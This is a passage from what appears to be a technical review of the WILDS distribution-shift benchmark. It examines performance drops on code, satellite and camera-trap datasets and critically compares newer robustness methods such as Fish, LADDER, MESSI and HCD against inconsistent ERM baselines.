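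Compared with ERM, the three methods lost 4.6 to 8.1 points in familiar repositories and 2.0 to 3.6 points in new ones. The larger loss in familiar repositories suggests that the methods may have removed knowledge of particular repositories, which matters more in familiar code.

Giving the model more information about the new repository may work better. Py150 includes the names of repositories and files, which the baselines didn't use. Other files from the same repository would help more directly, because they may define the missing methods.

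### Newer language models may know the test data

CodeGPT's original training data, CodeSearchNet, overlaps with Py150, so Koh and colleagues put all the shared repositories in the training set. They took both the ID and OOD test files from the remaining repositories, so CodeGPT's earlier training gave it no advantage on either test set.

Such overlap is much harder to rule out for newer language models. Py150 consists of public GitHub code collected for a 2016 paper, so a model trained on a large share of public code has probably been trained on many of the test files. A high score could then reflect memorization, and the ID–OOD gap could shrink simply because the "new" repositories were in the training data.

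The Amazon reviews pose a similar risk because they come from a public dataset released with a 2019 paper, and their star ratings are also public. For both tasks, a safer test would use reviews or repositories that appeared after the model's training data were collected. It should also give the model the same amount of input as the original test, because a code model that receives a whole repository has an easier task than CodeGPT had with 256 tokens.

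## What happens to satellite image models in new years and countries?

FMoW tests satellite image models on later years, and PovertyMap tests them on new countries. Average performance falls only moderately on both datasets. The largest losses are in Africa for FMoW and in rural areas for PovertyMap.

### Land use in later years

In FMoW, a model assigns each image to one of 62 kinds of building or land use, such as a shopping mall or a road bridge. Koh and colleagues trained DenseNet-121 on 76,863 images from before 2013. They tested it on 11,327 images from the same period and on 22,108 images from 2016 and later. No test location appears in the training set, so even the score on the same-period (ID) images measures accuracy at new places.

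Average accuracy fell from 59.7% on the earlier images to 53.0% on the later ones, and to 48.1% on those from 2017, the last year in the test set. Worst-region accuracy fell from 58.3% in Europe, the worst region before 2013, to 32.3% in Africa, the worst region afterwards. Accuracy within Africa fell by more than this 26.0-point difference. The table combines the accuracies with image counts from *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts* (Crasto and Rolf, 2025).

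| Region | Training images | Accuracy before 2013 (%) | Accuracy from 2016 (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 1,582 | 69.1 (2.6) | 32.3 (1.3) | 36.8 |
| Oceania | 1,641 | 69.9 (0.5) | 59.1 (0.9) | 10.8 |
| Americas | 20,973 | 61.4 (0.4) | 55.7 (0.5) | 5.7 |
| Asia | 17,809 | 58.9 (1.2) | 55.4 (1.0) | 3.5 |
| Europe | 34,816 | 58.4 (0.8) | 55.6 (0.5) | 2.8 |

Africa accounts for 12% of the later test images. If we weight each region's drop by its share of those images, the drops add up to 8.2 points, of which 4.3 come from Africa. The official average fell by only 6.7 points because the two test sets have different mixes of regions.

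The score of 69.1% for Africa is probably based on few images. If Africa makes up 2% of the ID test set, as it does in training, the score is based on about 230 images and has a standard error of 3 points, which is too small to explain a 36.8-point drop.

### Why does Africa lose the most?

A shortage of training images can't fully explain Africa's drop in accuracy, because Oceania has almost as few images and loses less than a third as much. Koh and colleagues state that Oceania suffers no drop, but their regional results show a loss of 10.8 points. Oceania still has the highest accuracy of any region on later images. Koh and colleagues suggest that its infrastructure resembles that of regions with plenty of data, while Africa is more distinct and may have changed more between 2002 and 2018.

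Later work supports the idea that resemblance matters. In *OT on the Map*, Zhang, Betti and colleagues (2026) trained separate models on FMoW images from 25 countries, setting aside the shift in time. They compared each model's accuracy in another country with that of a model trained there (a test-to-test comparison). They then tried to predict the drop in accuracy from the distance between the two countries' data, measured as the least total effort needed to turn one set of data points into the other.

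Distance in kilometres was the weakest predictor. A better one was the distance between features from GeoCLIP, a model that converts coordinates into features it has learned from geotagged photos. On FMoW, the rank correlation between this feature distance and the change in accuracy was about −0.65. Places that look alike can be far apart, which fits the explanation for Oceania, although Zhang and colleagues didn't test it directly.

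The mix of labels also differs by region. Africa has far fewer recreational facilities and far more single-unit homes than other regions. This alone can change a model's accuracy. A model that is right on 75% of recreational facilities and 30% of single-unit homes would score 66% on a set of images with four-fifths facilities and one-fifth homes, but 39% if those shares were reversed.

But a fixed difference between Africa and the rest of the world can't explain why models did so well on images from Africa before 2013. The label mix within Africa would also have to change over time. Koh and colleagues found no similarly large change in labels between the earlier and later images, but they compared the whole dataset, which could hide a change within Africa.

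They also considered whether a new sensor explained the decline in accuracy. The WorldView-3 satellite began supplying images in 2014, and the model might have failed on its unfamiliar images. But accuracy declined gradually, with no sharp drop when the satellite came into use, so they concluded that other factors were responsible. The lack of a sharp drop is good evidence against a sudden effect, but weaker evidence against a gradual one, since the new satellite's share of the images may have grown over several years.

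### How the shifts in time and region compound

The model's accuracy on the other four regions combined fell by about 4.4 points between the two periods. If its accuracy in Africa had fallen by the same amount, it would have been about 65% instead of 32.3%. The drop in Africa is therefore larger than the separate effects of time and region added together.

In the mixed-to-test comparison, Koh and colleagues replaced half of the training images with an equal number from 2013 to 2018.

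| Training images | Test images | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-region accuracy (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2013 | Before 2013 | 59.7 | 58.3 | 1.4 |
| Before 2013 | Later | 53.0 | 32.3 | 20.7 |
| Both periods | Before 2013 | 59.0 | 56.9 | 2.1 |
| Both periods | Later | 57.4 | 48.6 | 8.8 |

The model's accuracy varies widely between regions only when it classifies later images without having trained on any. Testing it on older images from every region would not reveal its weakness in Africa, and averaging its accuracy over all later images would hide most of that weakness.

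Including recent images in training recovers 16.3 of the 26.0 points lost in the worst region and only slightly reduces accuracy on older images. But the recent half of the mixed training set may also contain more African images, which could explain part of the improvement. Africa's share of the images is 2% in the original training set, 4% in the validation set from 2013 to 2016, and 12% in the later test set. Koh and colleagues don't report how many images in the mixed set come from each region, so we can't separate the effect of newer images from the effect of more African ones.

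The finding also applies only to models trained on all five regions. Zhang and colleagues showed in country-to-country experiments that a model trained in one country can lose accuracy in another, even without a shift in time.

Time and place can also interact through the growing season. *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* (2026) reports that accuracy in identifying crops fell from 64.6% at familiar types of site to 40.2% at European ones. Much of this apparent effect of geography came from using images taken at the wrong point in the local season, which a user can correct by choosing different dates.

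### Methods that treat years as domains

On the later FMoW images, worst-region accuracy was 32.3% with ERM, compared with 31.7% with CORAL, 30.8% with Group DRO and 30.0% with IRM. The largest gap, between ERM and IRM, is only about two standard errors, but all three methods also had lower average accuracy than ERM.

With years as the domains, Group DRO gave more weight to the hardest year. Using regions instead might not have helped much either, because Group DRO favors domains with high training loss. Africa was one of the easiest regions before 2013, so it would not necessarily have received more weight.

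Newer methods that use years have had similar trouble. *Wild-Time* (2022), a benchmark for shifts over time, compared 13 methods and found none that was consistently more robust than ERM. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, did raise average accuracy on FMoW. Their method, LADDER, trains a separate classifier for each year on shared features. It then compares the visual style of the unlabeled test images with that of each training year, and gives year e the weight

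w_e = exp(−d_e / τ) / Σ_j exp(−d_j / τ),

where d_e is the difference in style and τ controls how strongly the closest years dominate. The sum covers only the most similar years.

With five seeds, LADDER's average accuracy was 50.2%, compared with 46.7% for ERM. Giving every year equal weight reached 49.7%, so most of this gain did not come from finding similar years. Worst-region accuracy rose only from 30.7% to 31.5%, an increase of less than one standard error. The drop from ID to OOD accuracy also barely changed, from 9.1 to 8.9 points.

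### Wealth in unseen countries

PovertyMap covers 19,669 villages and urban locations in 23 African countries. The model takes a satellite image with seven colour and infrared channels and one for night-time light, and predicts a survey-based index of household assets. Governments rarely carry out these surveys, so the aim is to estimate wealth in countries that have images but no recent survey data.

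Koh and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a small image model, on about 10,000 images from 13 or 14 countries and tested it on four or five others. They did this for five different divisions of the countries, called folds. In the mixed-to-test comparison, they drew the same number of training images from all the countries, including the test countries.

| Training countries | Test countries | Overall correlation | Rural | Urban |
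|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official set | Same as in training | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Official set | New | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| All countries | The same new countries | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The overall correlation falls by only 0.04 in new countries. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports a similar drop on one fold, from 0.868 to 0.830. But the official score, which uses the lower of the urban and rural correlations in each fold, falls from 0.57 to 0.45. Training on all the countries removes the drop.

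The overall correlation hides much of the damage because towns are usually richer than villages. A model can do well by telling the two apart, even if it ranks villages poorly. Suppose there are equally many urban and rural places, and the model gets the average and spread of wealth right in each group. If r is the correlation within each group, and the group averages are D within-group standard deviations apart, then

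overall correlation = (r + D²/4) / (1 + D²/4).

With D = 2.4, a fall in r from 0.57 to 0.45 lowers the overall correlation only from 0.82 to 0.77, which is close to the actual results.

Differences between countries probably explain part of the loss. In Kenya and Uganda, a metal roof is a sign of wealth and a thatched roof a sign of poverty, but this may not hold elsewhere. Koh and colleagues also suggest that models relying on night-time light may struggle in rural areas, where there is little of it. Even so, removing the light channel lowered the correlation in new countries by 0.06 in rural areas and 0.04 overall.

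Rural areas aren't always harder. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.756 in rural areas and 0.516 in urban ones on another poverty dataset. One possible reason is that wealth varied little among that dataset's urban places, which makes a high correlation difficult to reach.

The ID scores for PovertyMap may be somewhat too high. Koh and colleagues randomly split the places within each training country, so training and test images can show overlapping land, which lets a model partly memorize the answers. The original study of these data prevented this overlap and found a much smaller drop in performance in new countries. The overlap could also raise the mixed-to-test score, so the shift itself may reduce performance less than the table suggests.

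Correlation also misses some errors that matter for aid. If a model underestimates the wealth of every village in a country by the same amount, the correlation within that country doesn't change, but the country looks poorer than it is. A 2026 study of crop yields in sub-Saharan Africa, *Do Foundation Model Embeddings Improve Cross-Country Crop Yield Generalisation?*, identifies this kind of difference in level as the main obstacle to predicting yields in a new country and concludes that satellite images alone can't overcome it.

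### Why the spread across folds is misleading

ERM's official score of 0.45 has a standard deviation of 0.06 across the five folds, partly because some test countries are harder than others. If every method does badly on the same hard fold, that fold increases each method's spread without making the methods' ranking less certain.

For two methods A and B tested on the same folds,

variance of (A − B) = s_A² + s_B² − 2 · cov(A, B),

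where s_A and s_B are their standard deviations and the covariance measures how far their scores rise and fall together. Suppose A scores 0.38, 0.42, 0.45, 0.48 and 0.52 on the five folds, and B scores 0.36, 0.41, 0.43, 0.45 and 0.50. Both have standard deviations of about 0.05. If we ignored the pairing, A's average lead of 0.02 would be only 0.6 standard errors. But A wins on every fold by 0.01 to 0.03, and the paired calculation gives a lead of about six standard errors.

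CORAL (0.44), IRM (0.43) and Group DRO (0.39) all scored below ERM on average. We can't judge how reliable those differences are from the standard deviations alone, so researchers should compare the methods fold by fold. But the spread across folds is the relevant figure for someone who wants to know how well a model will do in another country.

### Giving the model its location

Crasto and Rolf trained models that take both an image and its coordinates as input. They also tested the older methods using the scored groups as domains, which are regions for FMoW and urban or rural areas for PovertyMap. The numbers in parentheses are standard errors. The FMoW scores are higher than in the original study mainly because Crasto and Rolf used CLIP, a much larger image model.

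| Method | FMoW, worst region (%) | FMoW, average (%) | PovertyMap, lower of urban and rural | PovertyMap, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 47.6 (0.9) | 67.1 (0.1) | 0.45 (0.03) | 0.78 (0.02) |
| CORAL | 49.4 (0.7) | 65.3 (0.3) | 0.39 (0.05) | 0.76 (0.03) |
| IRM | 48.4 (1.3) | 64.7 (0.1) | 0.41 (0.04) | 0.77 (0.02) |
| Group DRO | 50.0 (1.2) | 65.0 (0.6) | 0.41 (0.04) | 0.77 (0.02) |
| D³G with coordinates | 55.8 (0.7) | 66.6 (0.1) | 0.46 (0.04) | 0.79 (0.02) |
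| FiLM with coordinates | 51.7 (2.0) | 66.9 (0.8) | 0.57 (0.03) | 0.82 (0.02) |

Using the scored groups as domains may have helped Group DRO slightly on FMoW, where its lead over ERM is 1.6 standard errors, but it didn't help on PovertyMap. So the choice of domains doesn't fully explain the poor results in 2021.

D³G trains a separate classifier for each region and combines their predictions based on how similar the image's location is to each region. FiLM uses the location to rescale and shift the image features, so the same visible feature can affect the prediction differently in different places. When Crasto and Rolf replaced the coordinates with a plain group label, D³G's worst-region accuracy on FMoW fell to 51.7% and FiLM's score on PovertyMap fell to 0.43. The coordinates therefore account for much of the improvement.

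The models in the table process coordinates with GeoCLIP, which adds information from outside the two datasets. That outside information matters little on PovertyMap, where FiLM still reached 0.56 with a location component trained from scratch. Location probably helps there because nearby places tend to be similarly wealthy, even across a border, so the model can draw on neighbouring countries in the training set. If so, the benefit should be smaller for a country with no surveyed neighbours, but these experiments didn't test that separately.

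## Do training algorithms designed since 2021 do better?

Some newer algorithms beat standard training (ERM) on particular datasets, but the gains are uneven and hard to compare. Fish, one of the earliest, beat ERM on four of six WILDS datasets but scored nine points below it on the camera trap photos. Three papers from 2026 test their methods on the same photos against baselines that score lower than the original ERM model.

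### How Fish matches gradients

Shi, Seely and colleagues proposed Fish in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*. It favours updates that reduce the loss in several domains at once. Let G_A and G_B be the gradients of the average loss in domains A and B. A small step of size η that reduces the loss in A changes the loss in B by about

−η · (G_A · G_B).

If the product is positive, the step helps in both domains. Suppose one parameter controls how far a model relies on the shape of an animal's horns, and another how far it relies on a waterhole in the background. The direction that reduces the loss is (1, 3) at camera A and (1, −2) at camera B. The product is 1 − 6 = −5, so a step that helps at A does harm at B. The average direction is (1, 0.5), so ERM still increases the model's reliance on the waterhole. Shi and colleagues therefore reward agreement between gradients:

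average loss − γ · (average of G_i · G_j over pairs of domains).

Minimizing this directly requires second derivatives, which are expensive for a large network. Fish approximates it with ordinary gradient steps:

1. Copy the parameters θ to θ̃.
2. Go through the domains in random order. For each one, draw a minibatch and take a gradient step of size α on the copy.
3. Move the original parameters part of the way towards the copy: θ ← θ + ε(θ̃ − θ).

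With two domains, let g₁ and g₂ be their gradients at the starting point. By the time the copy reaches domain 2, it has already moved, so the gradient there is about g₂ − α·H₂g₁, where H₂ is the matrix of second derivatives. The two steps together move the copy by

−α(g₁ + g₂) + α²·H₂g₁.

The first term is the ERM update. Averaged over both orders of the domains, the second term equals

(α²/2) · ∇(g₁ · g₂),

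which pushes the parameters towards greater agreement.

Shi and colleagues tested the idea on artificial images of squares and ovals. In each training domain, colour predicted the shape, but every domain used different colours. With ten training domains, Fish classified all the test images correctly, while ERM did no better than guessing. ERM reached 95% accuracy with 40 or more domains, probably because so many colours are harder to memorize. Several WILDS datasets have hundreds of training domains, so Fish may have a smaller advantage on them.

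### Fish on six WILDS datasets

The table compares Fish with the benchmark's ERM scores and with ERM models that Shi and colleagues trained themselves.

| Dataset | Fish | ERM, benchmark | ERM, trained by Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PovertyMap (overall correlation) | 0.80 | 0.78 (0.03) | 0.77 (0.05) |
| Camelyon17 | 74.7 | 70.3 (6.4) | 70.5 (12.1) |
| FMoW | 34.6 | 32.8 (0.5) | 30.9 (1.5) |
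| CivilComments | 72.8 | 56.0 (3.6) | 58.1 (1.7) |
| iWildCam | 22.0 | 31.0 (1.3) | 25.1 (0.2) |
| Amazon | 53.3 | 53.8 (0.8) | 53.3 (0.8) |

Fish comes close to the best method on Amazon, but on iWildCam it is 9.0 points below the benchmark's ERM and 10.8 below CORAL, although Shi and colleagues claim it comes close there too. Fish also scored lower than ERM on DomainBed's camera trap photos (45.1% compared with 47.2%). Shi and colleagues attribute the poor results of robustness methods on iWildCam and Amazon to the large number of domains.

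The gains also need qualification. On PovertyMap, the score is the overall correlation, not the official metric. On Camelyon17, results vary so much between seeds that a lead of a few points is weak evidence of a better algorithm. An appendix gives scores of 79.5 (6.0) for Fish and 73.3 (9.9) for ERM on an older version of the benchmark. With ten seeds, the 6.2-point difference is only about 1.7 standard errors.

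An experiment on FMoW tests whether Fish helps because it matches gradients between domains. Shi and colleagues ran Fish with random groups of images in place of years and regions. On the older version of FMoW, worst-region accuracy was 31.7% with ERM, 33.4% with random groups and 34.3% with the real domains. Most of the improvement therefore came from the training procedure itself, and the remaining 0.9 points are less than one standard error. Shi and colleagues also derived a version of Fish with an adjustable γ and found that changing γ made little difference, which is surprising if gradient agreement is the main source of the gains.

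The largest gain is on CivilComments, where sampling toxic and non-toxic comments equally had already raised the benchmark's score to 69.2%. Fish may benefit from similar balancing, because its basic form takes one minibatch from each domain per round, regardless of the domain's size. But balancing may not fully explain the gain, because it usually lowers average accuracy and Fish largely avoided this. On the older version, Fish's average accuracy was 91.4%, compared with 92.2% for ERM and 89.4% for Group DRO.

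The paper has two ERM columns, one from the benchmark and one for models that Shi and colleagues trained. For Camelyon17, FMoW and CivilComments, Shi and colleagues' ERM scores are the same in the main table and in the appendix on the older data, but the Fish scores differ. The main table therefore appears to compare new Fish results with old ERM results, so the benchmark's ERM column is the safer reference.

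### How LISA mixes examples

LISA changes the training examples instead of the objective. It builds on mixup, which blends two examples and their labels:

x = λ·x_i + (1 − λ)·x_j

y = λ·y_i + (1 − λ)·y_j

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Ordinary mixup chooses the pairs at random. LISA, introduced in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (2022), restricts the pairs in two ways.

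Intra-label mixing combines examples with the same label from different domains. For instance, it might blend a photo of an impala at a waterhole with a photo of one in woodland. The blended image is still labeled "impala", but its background is a mixture of the two, which makes the background a less useful clue to the species.

Intra-domain mixing combines examples from the same domain, usually with different labels. For example, blending 70% of an impala photo with 30% of an empty photo from the same camera produces an image labeled 70% "impala" and 30% "empty". Both photos have the same background, so only the animal can account for the difference between their labels.

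At each training step, LISA uses intra-label mixing with probability p_sel, which is chosen by cross-validation, and intra-domain mixing otherwise. In the paper's experiments, intra-label mixing helped more when there were many domains or when the misleading correlations were fairly weak. Intra-domain mixing helped more when the domain was strongly correlated with the label.

Unlike CORAL, intra-label mixing doesn't push the features of different species together. But it can't help with a species that appears at only one training camera, because there is no photo of that species from another camera to pair with. Many of the rare species that largely determine iWildCam's macro F1 may appear at only one or a few training cameras.

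### What the leaderboard standardized

A public leaderboard was meant to make claims about such methods comparable. It uses the metrics that the WILDS package computes on the official test sets, so two papers can't use different test photos or definitions of macro F1. Researchers prepare one file of predictions for each run, and a script combines the runs into a final score.

Koh and colleagues asked for ten seeds on Camelyon17, and the WILDS documentation advises against developing a method on that dataset alone. The leaderboard separately lists entries that use MegaDetector.

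Baselines can differ in quality even on a shared test set, because researchers can still choose a different network, image size, loss or number of training cameras. Each of these choices can matter more than the algorithm. The WILDS team no longer actively maintains the leaderboard, so the evidence for newer claims comes mainly from tables in the papers that propose the methods.

### LADDER: better accuracy, almost the same macro F1

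LADDER gave a small gain on FMoW, and Jiang and colleagues also tested it on iWildCam. There, it uses one classifier per training camera and weights each by how similar that camera's style is to the new camera's. This requires unlabeled photos from the new camera, which ERM doesn't use.

The table shows results over five seeds, with the benchmark's ERM for comparison. The last column averages accuracy over the 35 test cameras with at least 50 photos.

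| Method | Accuracy (%) | Macro F1 | Accuracy averaged over cameras (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 42.3 (5.5) | 11.2 (1.4) | 33.3 (7.6) |
| ARM-CML | 54.1 (1.0) | 14.7 (0.6) | 49.5 (0.8) |
| LADDER, equal weights | 44.4 (1.0) | 4.5 (0.3) | 34.1 (0.8) |
| LADDER, weights for each photo | 58.0 (3.1) | 14.4 (0.7) | 48.2 (1.2) |
| LADDER | 61.7 (1.8) | 11.6 (0.7) | 50.0 (0.8) |
| ERM, benchmark | 71.6 (2.5) | 31.0 (1.3) | – |

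LADDER's accuracy is 19.4 points higher than its own ERM baseline's, a difference of more than seven standard errors. Its macro F1 is only 0.4 points higher, well within the noise. By the official metric, the best method in the study is ARM-CML, an older method that gives the model a summary of other unlabeled photos from the same camera.

Improvement on a common class can raise accuracy much more than macro F1. About a third of iWildCam's photos are empty. If a model recognizes 90% of them instead of 40%, its accuracy rises by about 17 points. But if macro F1 is an average over 100 classes, raising the F1 score for "empty" from 50% to 90% adds only 0.4 points.

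The ERM baseline is also far below the original, at 11.2 compared with 31.0. Jiang and colleagues used 64 training cameras, whereas the official training set has 243. They also used a loss that gives each photo of a class with n photos a weight proportional to

(1 − β) / (1 − βⁿ), with β = 0.999.

The loss gives a photo from a class with 10 photos about 100 times as much weight as one from a class with 10,000. In the original benchmark, weighting all classes equally lowered macro F1 from 31.0 to 26.2, so this loss may have hurt the baseline. Fewer cameras probably hurt it too, but the paper's main results don't separate the two effects.

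LADDER's 61.7% accuracy is below the 71.6% that ERM reached in 2021. On FMoW, its average accuracy was 50.2%, also below the original ERM's 53.0%. The experiments show that weighting classifiers by style can help under these training conditions, but not that it would improve a stronger model.

### MESSI: aligning only some domains

Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, argue that methods like CORAL require too much agreement between domains. Suppose one feature predicts the label in domains 1 and 2 but is noise in domains 3 and 4, and another feature does the reverse. If the learned features must look the same in all four domains, they can't retain either signal. Each extra domain adds a constraint, so the learned features can lose more information about the label.

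Their method, MESSI, uses six small networks called experts. For each input, a router gives every expert a share π_m(x), and the final features are the weighted sum

z(x) = Σ_m π_m(x) · z_m(x).

Each expert aligns its features between two domains one class at a time. For a given expert and class, the penalty on domains i and j has the weight

σ(α·ρ_i) · σ(α·ρ_j),

where ρ_i is the average share that the router gives the expert for that class in domain i, and σ is the logistic function. With α = 4, the value for iWildCam, the weight is 0.96 if the expert handles all the examples in both domains and 0.25 if it handles none. The selection is therefore fairly soft, because a pair of domains that an expert never handles still gets about a quarter of the maximum weight.

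Nguyen and colleagues compared MESSI on iWildCam with two other methods that use experts, GMoE and OMoE. The scores are macro F1.

| Method | OOD validation | OOD test | ID test | ID–OOD gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMoE | 29.1 | 26.7 | 47.3 | 20.6 |
| OMoE | 29.1 | 28.0 | 47.3 | 19.3 |
| MESSI | 35.5 | 33.2 | 51.1 | 18.0 |
| ERM, benchmark | 37.4 | 31.0 | 47.0 | 16.0 |

MESSI beat OMoE by 5.2 points on the test cameras, but both rival methods scored below the original ERM. MESSI beat that ERM by 2.2 points on the test cameras but did worse than it on the validation cameras. MESSI also has a larger performance gap between familiar and new cameras than ERM, because it improved more on the familiar ones. The paper doesn't report how much these results vary between seeds.

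Nguyen and colleagues say that their setup does not reproduce leaderboard results. They used a different network and images of 224 by 224 pixels, whereas the example code in the WILDS package resizes iWildCam photos to 448 by 448. But their models processed 4.8 million training images, about three times as many as the original ERM did. Without an ERM model trained the same way, one can't tell how much of MESSI's score comes from the alignment.

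They did run such a comparison on PACS, the dataset of photos and stylized pictures. The same network with experts but no alignment reached 89.1%, and aligning every pair of domains lowered this to 87.1%. Selective alignment alone gave 89.0%. The full method, which adds penalties that encourage the router to make confident and balanced choices, gave 90.9%. These results support the claim that aligning everything does harm, but selective alignment improved on the network without alignment only when combined with the other penalties.

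### HCD: suppressing channels that identify the domain

Hierarchical causal dropout (HCD) is designed to remove features that identify the hospital or camera (Pei, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Learning domain-invariant features through channel-level sparsification for Out-Of Distribution Generalization*). It trains a small network that multiplies each feature by a number between 0 and 1. A penalty on the sum of these numbers pushes them toward 0, which switches features off. Other penalties reduce the information the remaining features carry about the domain and increase the information they carry about the label.

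To measure information, HCD builds a matrix K of similarities between the examples in a minibatch, scaled so that its diagonal adds up to 1. The entropy of the matrix is

S(K) = −log₂ tr(K²),

where tr(K²) is the sum of the squared entries. The information that features share with domains is

I = S(K_features) + S(K_domains) − S(K_both),

where K_both is the rescaled product of the two matrices, entry by entry. Take four patches, two from each of two hospitals. If the features are identical within each hospital and completely different between them, all three entropies are 1, so I = 1 bit. If the features instead pair each patch with one from the other hospital, the joint entropy is 2 and I = 0.

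HCD also swaps the mean and spread of the features between images and trains the model to give similar features before and after the swap. On tissue slides, this may have a similar effect to changing the stain. Random colour changes had already made Camelyon17 results much better and more stable, so the swap could account for much of the gain. The paper doesn't report results without it.

Pei and colleagues first learned features with ERM, HCD or a method called Bonsai, and then applied an existing robustness method. One such method, VREx, penalizes differences in loss between domains, and IRMX combines VREx with IRM.

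| Robustness method | Camelyon17, ERM features | Camelyon17, HCD features | iWildCam, ERM features | iWildCam, HCD features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | 75.7 (7.4) | 84.3 (2.6) | 28.8 (0.5) | 32.9 (0.6) |
| IRMX | 73.5 (9.3) | 85.9 (1.7) | 28.8 (0.5) | 31.1 (0.5) |
| Group DRO | 76.1 (6.5) | 86.2 (3.0) | 28.5 (0.6) | 33.1 (0.6) |
| VREx | 71.6 (7.9) | 86.6 (2.7) | 28.8 (0.5) | 31.6 (0.8) |

On Camelyon17, HCD features raised accuracy by 8.6 to 15.0 points and made it vary much less. All four results are well above the original ERM's 70.3%. Five seeds are fewer than the benchmark requires, but the gain is too large to be easily explained by chance. The results cover only one hospital.

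The iWildCam results are harder to interpret. Pei and colleagues call the scores accuracies, but they are close to the usual macro F1 scores and far below the usual accuracies of about 70%. If they are macro F1, HCD gained 2.3 to 4.6 points over ERM features and 0.1 to 2.1 over the original ERM. The paper describes HCD as trained from scratch, while the original iWildCam model started from ImageNet weights. That should put HCD at a disadvantage, so matching the original score could be an achievement. But the paper has no plain ERM result and doesn't make clear whether the ERM features also came from a network trained from scratch. This difference doesn't arise on Camelyon17, where the original models had no pretraining either.

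### The baselines differ more than the methods

The table puts the iWildCam results side by side, assuming that HCD's scores are macro F1.

| Method | Macro F1 | Comparison in the same paper | Gain over that comparison | Difference from the benchmark's ERM (31.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 22.0 | ERM, 25.1 | −3.1 | −9.0 |
| LADDER | 11.6 | ERM, 11.2 | 0.4 | −19.4 |
| MESSI | 33.2 | OMoE, 28.0 | 5.2 | 2.2 |
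| HCD with Group DRO | 33.1 | ERM features with Group DRO, 28.5 | 4.6 | 2.1 |

ERM's score ranges from 11.2 to 31.0 across these papers, a difference almost four times as large as the biggest gain from any method. The two highest scores, 33.2 and 33.1, are less than half a point above the 32.8 that CORAL reached in 2021. These comparisons therefore give little evidence that newer training algorithms alone have improved results on iWildCam.

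### Tests by other researchers

Comparisons by people who did not invent the methods deserve more weight. Wild-Time found no method consistently more robust than ERM to shifts over time, and Hong's repeat runs on Camelyon17 varied enough to hide most claimed improvements.

The LADDER paper adds some evidence of this kind, because Jiang and colleagues also tested five methods by other researchers. Among these, EQRM minimizes a high quantile of the losses across domains, and RDM makes the domains' loss distributions similar. DSNR and ARM-CML adapt their predictions using unlabeled test images.

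| Method | FMoW, worst region (%) | FMoW, average (%) | iWildCam, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.7 (1.9) | 46.7 (1.0) | 11.2 (1.4) |
| IRM | 29.1 (1.8) | 46.7 (0.5) | 6.2 (1.1) |
| EQRM | 28.9 (1.6) | 46.9 (0.6) | 10.5 (1.4) |
| RDM | 29.6 (1.7) | 47.2 (1.2) | 9.0 (1.8) |
| DSNR | 27.0 (1.9) | 45.5 (0.9) | 12.3 (1.1) |
| ARM-CML | 29.5 (1.5) | 47.9 (0.4) | 14.7 (0.6) |

None of the five beat ERM in FMoW's worst region. Only ARM-CML, which uses other photos from the test camera, clearly improved macro F1 on iWildCam. The three methods that use only the labeled training data, IRM, EQRM and RDM, all scored below ERM on both official metrics. Jiang and colleagues had no obvious reason to favour ERM over these methods, but a weak setup could have affected some methods more than others.

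Computing time is one obstacle to a broader test with equal tuning. According to the running times in the WILDS documentation, training and testing the default model once on all ten datasets takes 67 hours on a V100 graphics processor. Trying 20 settings per dataset and then repeating the best one with the original number of runs would take almost 1,600 hours for a single method, or about 65 days on one processor.

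## What do pretraining, data augmentation and unlabeled data change?

Larger pretrained models and augmentation designed for a particular dataset have raised OOD performance much more reliably than new training algorithms. On iWildCam, macro F1 at new cameras rose from 31.0 with the original ERM model to 46.0 in late 2022. Performance at familiar cameras rose almost as much, so most of the gap between new and familiar cameras remained. On Camelyon17, pretraining and augmentation each closed most of the gap between in-distribution and OOD performance. Unlabeled data clearly helped on only two of eight datasets.

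### Fine-tuning a model that matches images with captions

The original WILDS image models started either from ImageNet weights or from scratch. CLIP learned instead from a huge collection of images and their captions. It has an image network and a language network, and each turns its input into a list of numbers scaled to length 1. Let f_i be the result for image i and g_i the result for its caption. For a batch of pairs, training minimizes a contrastive loss:

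Σ_i { −log [ exp(f_i · g_i) / Σ_j exp(f_i · g_j) ] − log [ exp(f_i · g_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j · g_i) ] }.

The first term is small if an image matches its own caption better than the other captions in the batch, and the second is small if a caption matches its own image better than the other images. Suppose a batch has two pairs, and the product for an image is 0.8 with its own caption and 0.2 with the other. The first term for that image is 0.44, and it falls to 0.37 if training moves the products to 0.9 and 0.1.

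CLIP can classify photos without further training. It is given a caption for each class, such as "a photo of an impala", and picks the one closest to the photo. This zero-shot method does badly on WILDS. *Finetune like you pretrain* reports a macro F1 of 8.7 on photos from iWildCam's training cameras and 11.0 on photos from its new test cameras. The zero-shot model was not trained on either group, so a lower score on the test cameras would have been a sign that their photos are harder to classify. The scores show no such sign, but this is weak evidence because both are very low and the two sets contain different species.

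Fine-tuning makes CLIP far more useful. *Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Domain Generalization* (2023), which used several WILDS datasets, reports that even with few labeled examples, fine-tuned CLIP had higher ID and OOD accuracy than models pretrained only on images.

Plain fine-tuning adds a classification layer to the image network and trains both with the ordinary classification loss. *Finetune like you pretrain* (Goyal, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method called FLYP, which keeps the contrastive loss instead. It turns each label into a caption and trains the image and text networks to match photos with captions. The table shows the paper's results for a medium-sized version of CLIP. LP-FT trains the classification layer first and then the whole model.

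| Method | iWildCam, familiar cameras | iWildCam, new cameras | iWildCam gap | FMoW, ID accuracy (%) | FMoW, OOD worst region (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 8.7 | 11.0 | −2.3 | 20.4 | 18.7 |
| Classification layer only | 44.5 | 31.1 | 13.4 | 48.2 | 30.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 48.1 | 35.0 | 13.1 | 68.5 | 39.2 |
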